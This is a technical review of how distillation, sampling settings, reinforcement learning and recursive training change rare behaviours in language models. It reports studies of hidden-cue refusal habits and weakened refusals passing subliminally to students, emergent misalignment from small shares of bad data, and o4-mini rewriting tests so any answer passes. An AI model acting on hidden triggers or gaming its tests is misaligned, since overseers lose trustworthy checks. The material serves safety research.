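Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, using a habit that appears only under a narrow condition. They trained teachers to refuse harmless requests that contained a hidden cue, such as an out-of-place word or number. They then trained students on 3,000 ordinary instructions, using either the teachers' sampled answers or their probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The table shows the percentage of requests containing the cue that each model refused, for the cue that transferred best.

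| Student | Its teacher | Before distillation | Sampled text | Full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 99 | 0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 99 | 0 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 100 | 1.5 | 0 | 56.5 |
| Average | 99.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 57.5 |

This experiment varies how much of the teacher the student sees, not the direction of the divergence, so it is not evidence for either forward or reverse KL. The 57.5% is also a best case, from a cue that combined common words which could turn up separately in the training text. The other three cues produced refusals about 22% of the time under full probabilities, and the average over all four was 31%. Most of the results come from a single training run.

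The teachers' training may have made refusals slightly more likely even without the cue, which could explain how a student learned to respond to a cue missing from its training data. With the cue that transferred best, the teachers refused between 2.5% and 5.5% of test requests that did not contain it. If the student were trained on the teachers' full probabilities, its data would include small increases in the probability of refusal at the start of every answer, and perhaps larger ones where part of the cue appeared.

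Mansurov and colleagues conclude that sampled text did not transmit the habit at all, but their test could have missed a weak tendency. It used only each student's most likely answer, so a student with a 30% chance of refusing might never have refused in the test. They also measured the probability that the students assigned to the teacher's exact refusal sentence when a cue was present. For the larger Gemma student, the geometric mean probability per token rose from about 4% to 25% after training on sampled text. Ordinary fine-tuning could also have caused this rise, and they did not compare this student with one trained by an unmodified teacher.

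The students refused in their own words and never repeated the teacher's refusal sentence word for word, as one would expect if they had learned how likely the teacher was to begin a refusal but had seldom seen a complete one. Some described the cue as an error in the request, which an auditor could easily mistake for sensible input checking.

### Broad traits need less information

A broad trait affects many of the teacher's answers, so each sampled answer contains some evidence of it. A narrow habit may leave no trace in the text unless the condition that triggers it occurs. For example, a student can learn carelessness from almost any transcript if the coding demonstrator is careless in everything it writes. But if the demonstrator is careless only when a deadline is an hour away, transcripts without deadlines contain little evidence of the habit.

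Mansurov and colleagues found this contrast when they trained teachers on questions from two science benchmarks. Their students improved about as much with sampled text as with full probabilities, although the distillation data contained no benchmark questions. On one benchmark, the average gain was 4.8 percentage points either way, but that is only about ten more correct answers out of 198. The stronger evidence is the smallest Qwen student's score on the other benchmark, which rose from 50% to 57% with sampled text, whereas a student of an unmodified teacher scored 49%. The Gemma students hardly improved on that benchmark, perhaps because the larger one started at 89%.

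Broad traits can even pass through text that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Weakened refusals can also pass to a student this way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two teachers' refusals by subtracting different amounts of the refusal direction from their internal activity. The teachers then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and students built on the same model were trained on the answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model answered.

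| Change to the teacher | Llama 2 teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Distillation on harmless data can weaken a student's refusals even when the teacher is sound, so the fair comparison is with the students in the first row. The Qwen student's compliance rose steadily, and at the largest change it took on 61% of its teacher's extra compliance. The Llama student's compliance hardly changed until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, and then it took on 25% to 32% of the extra compliance.

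König and colleagues interpret the Llama results as a threshold. But they tested each student on only 100 requests, so the difference between 2% and 5% could be chance, and a steep but gradual rise would look much the same. At the largest change, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers were garbled. The researchers didn't try subtracting a random direction, which would have shown whether the students were responding to the loss of refusals or to a disturbance in the text.

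### Why a shared base model matters

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which works like a steering vector. This shift makes the teacher talk about owls when asked about animals, and also slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same base model can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the teacher's liking for owls.

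They tested this by removing the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, which almost entirely stopped the trait from transferring. Undoing the change along the corresponding vector in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. In one Qwen model, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated preferences, and students did not learn to prefer those animals from numbers.

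The same account explains why transfer usually fails between different models. How a shift affects the choice of numbers depends on incidental details of a particular model's weights. A vector taken from Qwen made Qwen's numbers easier for Qwen to predict, but the corresponding vector in OLMo, another open model, made them harder for OLMo to predict.

The effect may also depend on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the original weights fixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) goes further and attributes the effect to LoRA. One result from Mansurov and colleagues is hard to reconcile with either account. They trained all the weights, and their smallest Qwen student still improved on a science benchmark after training on number sequences from a larger model. It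 scored 56%, compared with 47% when the numbers came from an unmodified teacher. This was a single run with two models from the same family.

### Attitudes to harm in correct science answers

A shared base model seems to matter less when the teacher writes ordinary text. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one more willing to accept harm to people and one less willing. Both versions and the unmodified model answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept one correct answer per question from each model, and this training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then trained smaller students with different base models on each set.

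The test put each model in charge of some operation, where it had to choose between its goal and avoiding a risk of harm to people. These are the percentages of scenarios in which the models avoided the harm:

| | Harm-accepting version | Unmodified version | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 25 | 51 | 56 |
| Its Qwen2.5 student | 31 | 46 | 59 |
| Its Granite student | 28 | 45 | 52 |

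A third student, from the Mistral family, showed the same order. In a repeat with a Mistral teacher, the effect was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed. Transfer between model families therefore happens, but not reliably.

The experiment shows that a student can learn a tendency that appears in none of its training examples. It doesn't show what happens to a habit that appears 1% of the time, because accepting harm wasn't rare in these teachers. Tests of whether the students refused harmful requests showed no consistent difference, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the change.

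About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of the effect. At these positions, the two modified teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary words such as "rather" or "how". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of training, the gap between the two Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and the gap between the Qwen2.5 students fell from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions hardly changed the gap for Qwen2.5 and slightly widened it for Granite. A gap remained even when another model paraphrased the answers.

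These results don't necessarily contradict the steering-vector account. One model's number choices have associations that other models mostly don't share, but a preference for certain words or ways of reasoning could have similar associations in any model trained on human text. That would explain why science answers can transmit a tendency between model families when number sequences usually can't. Neither research group tested this directly.

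### What coding agents inherit

Coding agents often learn from complete records of a teacher's work, including commands and edits as well as text. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen-based student trained on Claude's recorded runs. Oderinwale sorted both agents' steps into kinds of action, such as searching a repository, editing a file or running a test, and compared how often each agent used them.

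The student used every kind of action its teacher used, but less evenly. The entropy of its actions was 0.41 bits lower, equivalent to choosing among about a quarter fewer equally common actions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the student's and teacher's action distributions was 0.25 bits, out of a maximum of 1. The divergence between different generations of models within a family was about twice as large, at 0.52 bits.

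This student kept its teacher's range of actions but relied on some of them more than the teacher did. The figures don't show which actions became rarer. The categories also don't separate safe actions from unsafe ones, since running a test and running a command that switches off a permission check could both count as ordinary steps. One pair of agents is too few to establish whether distillation generally has this effect.

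In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers gave a teacher agent a preference for a particular unsafe action, then had it carry out safe tasks that didn't call for that action. They removed any record containing related keywords, but a student trained on the remaining records still inherited the preference.

### How much a small share of bad examples matters

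Training data can also contain the bad behaviour openly. If 5% of the examples are bad, a faithful imitator would misbehave 5% of the time in similar situations and not at all in others. Experiments have found less misbehaviour than this on standard tests, but much more in particular contexts or after further training.

Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. For example, models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that reported rates of emergent misalignment depend on the data, the model and the training set-up, and that two models with the same rate may misbehave in entirely different ways.

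Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000 for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). With health advice, GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong. With code, mild misalignment appeared at 75%. The model began to change below these apparent thresholds. An internal feature associated with toxic characters became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) similarly found that an internal signal of cheating rose with the share of cheating examples.

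Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. When the model is later trained on bad examples, making a malicious character more active helps it predict them, but that character also affects its answers on other subjects. If they are right, a small share of bad examples could shift the model's general tendencies before tests of its answers show a change.

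#### Clean tests can hide the change

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found misbehaviour at lower shares of bad training data by changing the test questions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 22% with 20% insecure code and 25% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates in that format were 31% and 43%. Even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment.

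On average, raising the share of insecure code from 0% to 20% affected misalignment far more than raising it from 20% to 90%. For some questions, though, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

The two groups may have got such different results on standard questions because their good examples differed. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code written for similar requests, so nothing in a request showed which kind of answer to expect. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chat, so their models could learn to behave badly only when a request looked like programming. In another of their experiments, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 9% of its answers were misaligned when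 a question mentioned a fishing trip.

#### A few cheats that later become common

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the bad examples got into the data by accident. The researchers asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a program that came with its own test. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test so that any answer would pass. The researchers kept every run that passed, as developers commonly do. In about 1.2% of the 15,599 runs they kept, o4-mini had cheated.

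Students trained on these runs almost never cheated at first, as expected if they had faithfully copied a habit with a 1.2% rate. The researchers then trained them further with a reward for passing the test, and two of the larger Qwen students came to cheat on more than 96% of puzzles. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had done. When the researchers removed the cheats from its training data and repeated the reward training, it hardly cheated at all. Its later cheating therefore depended on the rare examples, even though a test straight after distillation would have found almost no cheating. Other students cheated less, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout.

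Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating runs in datasets of 2,000 runs. After reward training, a small Llama model cheated about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it reached that rate sooner when the share was higher. Two small Qwen models cheated 19% and 40% of the time with a 5% share, and about half the time with larger shares. The instruction-tuned version of one of these Qwen models learned to cheat on 60% of puzzles from the reward alone, so demonstrations are not the only source of cheating.

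The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number, at least in models this small. The same small Llama model cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the original dataset, which had about 190 cheats among 15,599 runs. It cheated far more after training on the smaller dataset, which had only 100 cheats but a 5% share. Earlier work on deliberately poisoned data found instead that a fixed number of bad examples was enough, regardless of the dataset's size.

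Changing the share had a more gradual effect when the bad influence was a general attitude. Tang and Yen mixed science answers from the harm-accepting teacher with answers from the unmodified one. As the harm-accepting teacher's share fell from 100% to 75%, 50% and 25%, the Granite student's rate of avoiding harm rose from 28% to 35%, 38% and 47%. With no answers from that teacher, the rate was 45%, so taking a quarter of the answers from it had no measurable effect on this student. They didn't test shares between 0% and 25%.

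The harm from bad examples depends on more than their share and type. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much individual training examples contribute to emergent misalignment and found large differences. The most influential examples also varied between model families and sizes, so the same 5% of bad data could harm one student much more than another.

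## How on-policy training, sampling settings and reinforcement learning change rare behaviour

A student that trains on a fixed set of a teacher's answers never learns what the teacher would do after one of the student's own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers. The teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every position in an answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student then writes new answers and the process repeats. DAgger works similarly, but uses a demonstrator's actions instead of next-token probabilities.

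### Situations the student never reaches

Suppose a teacher model on a coding task reads the deployment notes before it changes a database, and always stops if they show that the database holds live customer records. A student that never opens the notes never reaches the point where the teacher would stop, so on-policy training gives it no practice at stopping there. The teacher's own transcripts would have included the stop. On-policy training may still make the student more likely to open the notes, but under reverse KL this effect is weak if the student almost never opens them.

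*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested training students on a mixture of the teacher's answers and their own. Students that trained only on their own answers usually did best at mathematics, with 67.2% accuracy on one benchmark against 64.5% for an even mixture. But accuracy on such a benchmark would barely change if a student no longer stopped in a situation that rarely arises.

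A common shortcut in the method also makes rare choices harder to learn. It scores only the token the student wrote, with a reward of log p − log q, instead of comparing full sets of probabilities. If the teacher stops 2% of the time and the student 0.2%, the student gets a reward of 2.3 when it stops, but it stops only once in 500 visits to the situation. If its rate is 0.0002%, it stops once in 500,000 visits. *DOPD* (2026) reports that students did better when the loss covered more of the teacher's probabilities, and best when it covered the whole vocabulary, though this took more memory.

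The teacher can also become less reliable on text it would not have written. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, had a small student begin solutions to competition mathematics problems and a much larger teacher finish them. According to a curve they fitted to the results, the teacher's success rate fell from about 75% after short beginnings towards 41% as the beginnings got longer. After the student underwent on-policy distillation, the rate fell towards 23% instead.

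Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that the teacher's probabilities flatten out on such text, so training only reinforces the student's existing habits. The flattening is plausible, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the reverse KL formula. If the teacher's probabilities are completely flat, the loss is lowest when the student's are too, so training would push the student to act more randomly. In a long session, the student may therefore risk inventing actions as much as losing them.

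### Which divergence works on the student's own text

Studies from 2026 disagree about this, as the studies of refusals did. In experiments by Liu, Lou and colleagues, training with forward KL collapsed after about 50 steps. The student's entropy rose sharply, and its score on a mathematics test fell towards zero and did not recover. Training with Jensen–Shannon divergence was more stable, and reverse KL did best. They argue that forward KL fails because it makes the student cover everything the teacher might write, in contexts that are already unusual for the teacher.

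Jin and colleagues saw no such collapse. On one benchmark, forward KL scored 67.2% and reverse KL scored 67.8%, and forward KL did slightly better on one of the other three tests. *DOPD* found Jensen–Shannon better than either. The studies used different models and data, so it isn't clear why forward KL failed in one of them.

Training with reverse KL can make a student uncertain less often than its teacher, a change that accuracy doesn't measure. Jin and colleagues counted the positions where a model was very unsure of the next token, with an entropy of at least 1 nat. These made up 18.5% of the teacher's text but only 6.8% of the text from a student trained with reverse KL. To address this, they kept reverse KL everywhere and added forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeded 0.8 nats. This raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 percentage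 points for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A plain bonus for randomness kept entropy about as high, but the student matched the teacher less closely at the uncertain positions.

The remedy wouldn't protect the careful stop, which has a probability of 2%, because it preserves choices only where the teacher gives several options substantial probability. The coding demonstrator's 97/2/1 split has an entropy of 0.154 nats, far below the threshold, so the student would train on reverse KL alone. Even a 70/20/10 split only just qualifies.

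*E2-OPSD* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies self-distillation with a teacher that has seen the solution. Forward KL made the student persistently more random than its teacher. The method therefore uses forward KL for tokens where the student's entropy is below the teacher's and reverse KL where it is above. This raised the average mathematics score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 47.6%. Adding the 0.8-nat remedy to the same self-distillation set-up had not helped.

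In the coding example, whether the switch could restore a lost stop depends on what replaced it. A student that never stops and takes shortcuts 1 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.056 nats, below the teacher's 0.154, so it gets forward KL, which pushes it strongly to stop more often. If it instead takes shortcuts 5 percent of the time, its entropy is 0.199 nats, above the teacher's, so it gets reverse KL and almost no push to recover the stop.

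Zucchet and Linderman separated the effect of the divergence from the effect of whether the student or the teacher writes the training text. Training on the student's own text slightly raised its entropy, and the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times as large. So when an on-policy student has less variety than its teacher, the usual cause is the reverse KL divergence that developers tend to use with on-policy training.

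### Temperature and truncated sampling

Even an imitator with perfect rates can lose a rare behaviour when it runs. Most language models have a temperature setting, T, which changes each probability p to

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, a lower one favours the common tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. Many systems also truncate. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach some total, such as 95%, and rescales them. If each action in the coding example were a single token, the rates in per cent would be:

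| Setting | Routine action | Stop | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 89.1 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Temperature 1 | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 99.5 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p at 98% | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Top-p at 95% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of at least one shortcut in 100 decisions falls from 63% to about 1%. The agent also stops about once in 2,400 decisions instead of once in 50.

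The stop survives slightly better than the shortcut in this table because it is twice as common, but it can lose that advantage if its wording varies. If a stop can begin with any of four equally likely words, each has a probability of 0.5%. At a temperature of 0.5, their combined probability falls to 0.01%, the same as for a shortcut that always begins with the same command.

Lowering the temperature strengthens whichever response is already the most likely, even in a rare situation. If an imitator refuses 99% of dangerous requests, a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 99.99%. But if it only faintly recognizes the danger in an unusual request and refuses 40% of the time, the same temperature lowers the rate to 31%, and at a temperature of zero it never refuses.

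Truncation also limits how much more frequent an action can become. A 95% cut-off multiplies the surviving probabilities by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, at each step. Over 100 steps, though, this can make a whole course of action up to about 170 times as likely.

These settings hide a behaviour without removing it from the model. Jin and colleagues tested their students with top-p at 80%, which is reasonable for mathematics. A developer who tested a coding agent that way would see no shortcuts, but a customer who ran the same model without truncation would see them 1% of the time. High temperature can also produce actions the demonstrator never took. If the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to deleting the database, a temperature of 1.5 raises it to about one in 11,000.

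Sharpening the teacher's probabilities during training is more permanent. Liu, Lou and colleagues tried a teacher temperature of 0.2 in on-policy distillation and found it made the student worse at mathematics. The same temperature would cut the coding teacher's target rate for stops from 2% to about four in a billion.

### An imitator that outplays its demonstrators

Losing rare actions can help if most of them are mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in transcripts of online chess games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They gave none of the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated the models by playing them against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

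At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The researchers call this transcendence and prove that it can't happen at a temperature of 1 if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The imitator then plays like a random member of the group, so its average result can't beat the best member's.

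Low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose ten players each play the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make a blunder that none of the others make. In the pooled data, the best move appears 60% of the time and each blunder 4%. At a temperature of 0.5, the imitator plays the best move 96% of the time, more often than any of the players it learned from.

Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. Moving from a temperature of 1 to nearly zero raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.2 percentage points across all positions, from 37.8% to 40%, but by more than 5 points in some. One good move at a critical moment can decide a game, just as avoiding one shortcut can prevent the loss of a database.

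The vote fails when players share the same errors. If six players in ten fall into the same trap, the imitator falls into it 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and every time at zero. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and *Transcendence* suggests that this may be because their errors were less varied. Their moves in common positions had lower entropy than those of the weaker groups, but this check left out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique.

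A vote also discards good moves that few people find. If one player in ten sees a winning sacrifice and the other nine make the same quiet move, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the sacrifice from 10% to 1.2%. Low temperature would likewise suppress both the coding demonstrator's shortcut, which is like a scattered blunder, and its stop, which is like the sacrifice. The researchers say that low temperature removes errors and gives no evidence of new ideas.

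### How a reward reweights imitated behaviour

After imitation, developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the imitator. In one situation, with p now the imitator's probabilities, q the new ones and r the reward for each action, the aim is to maximize

Σ q r − β Σ q log(q/p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Let Z be the sum of p exp(r/β) over all actions, and let q* be p exp(r/β)/Z, which is a valid set of probabilities. Substituting log q* = log p + r/β − log Z turns the objective into

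β log Z − β Σ q log(q/q*).

The last sum is the reverse KL from q*, which is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is q* = p exp(r/β)/Z.

Suppose a reward model scores finished tasks. The routine action gets 0, a stop gets −1 because it leaves the task undone, and a shortcut gets +1 because it finishes quickly. These are the resulting rates in per cent:

| Penalty β | Routine action | Stop | Shortcut |
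|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 96.6 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 92.7 | 0.26 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 39.5 | 0.005 | 60.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0000004 | 99.6 |

The ratio of two actions' probabilities is multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). With β at 0.5, the shortcut goes from half as common as the stop to 27 times as common. Which action becomes more common depends on the reward. If the stop scored +1 and the shortcut −1, stops would rise to 13% and shortcuts would fall to 0.12%.

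Sampling at a low temperature can hide the effect of a mild reward and amplify the effect of a strong one. After training with β at 0.5, a temperature of 0.5 reduces shortcuts from 7.1% to 0.6%. After training with β at 0.2, the shortcut is the most common action, so the same temperature raises it from 60% to 70%.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because this formula never gives zero probability to an action the starting policy allows. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) arrives at the same formula but attributes low diversity to it. Both can be right, because a stop rate of four in a billion is above zero, but hardly any user will ever see the stop.

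Penalizing forward KL instead would protect the stop slightly better but control the shortcut much worse. With the same rewards and β at 0.5, the best policy stops 0.5% of the time and takes the shortcut 51% of the time. Forward KL heavily penalizes dropping actions but only lightly penalizes making a rare one more common. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also describes forward KL as vulnerable to excessive rewards, and argues that neither direction of KL reliably preserves a model's range of strategies.

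### Losing actions that earn the same reward

If two actions earn the same reward, the formula keeps the original ratio of their probabilities. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) stress this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, because it means that the ideal result of reinforcement learning does not favour a common correct answer over a rare one. Actual training often does favour the common one, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites cases from several fields in which policies settled on a few outcomes although others earned equal or nearly equal reward.

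Chance is one reason reinforcement learning can make rare behaviours rarer. An action can earn a reward only when the model tries it, and each success makes the model more likely to try that action again and less likely to try others. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that in a simple setting without a KL penalty, two standard algorithms end up choosing the same action every time, even if several are equally good.

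A penalty helps preserve diversity, but its effect on accuracy varies by task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on the training problems, and is worthwhile only if the starting model is already capable. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers (RLVR). Using a small model, it compared six penalty strengths with replay, which keeps retraining the model on correct solutions it found earlier. On one planning task, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.93, against 0.56 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems. On another task, it cut the share of problems solved within eight attempts to 21%, against 82% for replay. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting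 that rewarding randomness directly may not be enough either.

Self-distillation adds a bias that persists even in the ideal solution. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied a version in which the teacher is given one of the student's correct answers. Most of those answers use the common approach, so the teacher favours it, and the student then uses it even more often. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, reinforcement learning with any KL penalty kept both, whereas self-distillation kept only one, however strong the penalty was.

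The same pattern appeared when a language model had to find paths through graphs. The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt but gained little from more attempts. It failed completely on a test that removed a link from some of the routes, because it had learned only the easy routes.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that falling entropy is not necessarily a loss, because much of the fall comes from dropping wrong answers, which are more varied than correct ones. If a model gives four answers equally often and two are wrong, removing those two halves its entropy without losing a correct answer. The paper proposes penalizing changes only among the correct answers. This is persuasive for mathematics, but for the coding agent it depends on who decides what is correct. If the reward marks a stop as a failure, losing that behaviour would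 count as an improvement.

These results apply to the situations that reinforcement learning trains on. In other situations, it may preserve more of a model's behaviour than supervised fine-tuning does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the forward KL objective of supervised fine-tuning makes a model cover new examples, which can take probability away from its older behaviour, whereas the reverse KL objective of reinforcement learning lets the model adjust something it already does and leave the rest unchanged. So a model trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks could keep refusing dangerous requests but stop asking before it changes a database.

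### Training repeatedly on model outputs

Chance also removes rare actions when each model learns from the previous model's outputs. Suppose the coding demonstrator produces 100 samples of the blocked update, an imitator copies the observed frequencies and produces 100 new samples, and each later imitator does the same with the latest set. The first set has a 37% chance of containing no shortcut. If a set contains none, the next imitator never takes the shortcut, and it can't return without fresh data. After ten rounds, the shortcut has disappeared from about 84% of such chains and the stop from about 70%.

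The shortcut's average rate across all chains stays at 1%, so it becomes more common in the chains where it survives, reaching about 6% after ten rounds. If the process continues long enough, every chain ends with a single action. This is the routine action in 97% of chains, stopping in 2%, and the shortcut in 1%.

A language model rarely assigns an action a probability of exactly zero, so a lost action could return by chance. Adding new samples from the original demonstrator is a more dependable way to restore it. If ten of the 100 samples in each round come from the demonstrator, a missing shortcut has about a 10% chance of reappearing per round, and a missing stop has about an 18% chance.

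Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They describe an early stage in which models lose the tails of the original distribution and a late stage in which little variety remains. When they fine-tuned a small language model over several rounds, each time on text generated by the previous round's model, quality declined. The decline was minor when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

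Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't usually throw the old data away. When they added each round's outputs to the existing data instead of replacing it, the error stayed bounded. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) responded with a theoretical setting in which even a small fixed share of synthetic data stops further data from improving the model. The dispute is therefore mostly about how closely real training resembles each set-up. All three papers measure overall error or quality more than what happens to particular rare behaviours.

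Keeping the old data preserves a rare action but not necessarily its rate. Suppose developers add ten rounds of synthetic text, each as large as the original data, and sample all of it at zero temperature, so that none of it contains a stop. The original data then make up one-eleventh of the combined data, and the overall stop rate falls from 2% to 0.18%.

Self-distillation is a fast version of the same loop. Zucchet and Linderman found that entropy collapsed when the teacher was always the latest copy of the student, but not when it was a running average that moved only 5% of the way towards the student at each update.

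Developers also filter outputs before training on them, which can change the rate of a rare behaviour faster than chance does. Suppose they keep only runs that finish the task, and that 90% of routine runs finish, as do all runs that take the shortcut and none that stop. The first round of filtering removes every stop, however many samples there are. The shortcut's rate rises a little each round, from 1% to 2.9% after ten rounds.

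## Keeping good rare behaviour while removing bad

Suppose that, when a permission check blocks an update, stopping is worth b points more than the routine action and taking a shortcut is worth c points less. Copying the coding demonstrator's split of 97% routine actions, 2% stops and 1% shortcuts gains 0.02b − 0.01c points per decision over always taking the routine action. Copying is therefore better only when c is less than 2b. An imitator that kept every stop but replaced every shortcut with the routine action would gain 0.02b, more than either alternative.

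Any real filter makes mistakes. If it removes a share m of the shortcuts and wrongly discards a share d of the stops, the result is worth 0.02(1 − d)b − 0.01(1 − m)c. The table shows the value per 1,000 blocked updates when a stop is worth 1 point and each filter removes 90% of the shortcuts.

| Imitator | Shortcut costs 1 | Shortcut costs 4 | Shortcut costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 10 | −20 | −80 |
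| Drops both rare actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorts perfectly | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Filter that loses 10% of the stops | 17 | 14 | 8 |
| Filter that loses 50% of the stops | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Filter that loses 90% of the stops | 1 | −2 | −8 |

A filter that loses half the stops does slightly worse than copying everything if shortcuts do little harm, and no better than dropping both rare actions if they do a lot. Losing 1% of the routine actions, by contrast, makes almost no difference, because the log has plenty more. A filter's overall accuracy hides the lost stops, because a filter that keeps only the routine action still makes the right choice for 98% of the records.

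In the calculation, b is the value of an average stop. If many of the demonstrator's stops are needless, b may be much lower than the value of a well-judged stop, and the developer also has to separate the well-judged stops from the needless ones.

### Weighting actions and weighting situations

A divergence cannot separate good rare actions from bad ones, because it depends only on how probable each action is. The simplest way to add the missing information is to multiply the loss for each example by a weight w. The best imitator under the logarithmic loss then has probabilities proportional to w × p, where p is the demonstrator's probability for the action. With weights of 1 for the routine action, 2 for a stop and 0 for a shortcut, the coding imitator would stop 4% of the time and never take the shortcut. A filter is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Raising the weight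 for a stop to 10 would make the imitator stop at 17% of blocked updates, most of which probably don't need it.

Oversampling a rare situation, or showing it to the imitator more often, doesn't change the proportions of the actions taken in it. If a developer repeats every record of a blocked update ten times, the rates that best fit the data are still 97, 2 and 1 percent. The imitator learns those rates more accurately, including the rate of shortcuts. Oversampling is therefore most useful for situations such as dangerous requests, where the demonstrator almost always does the right thing.

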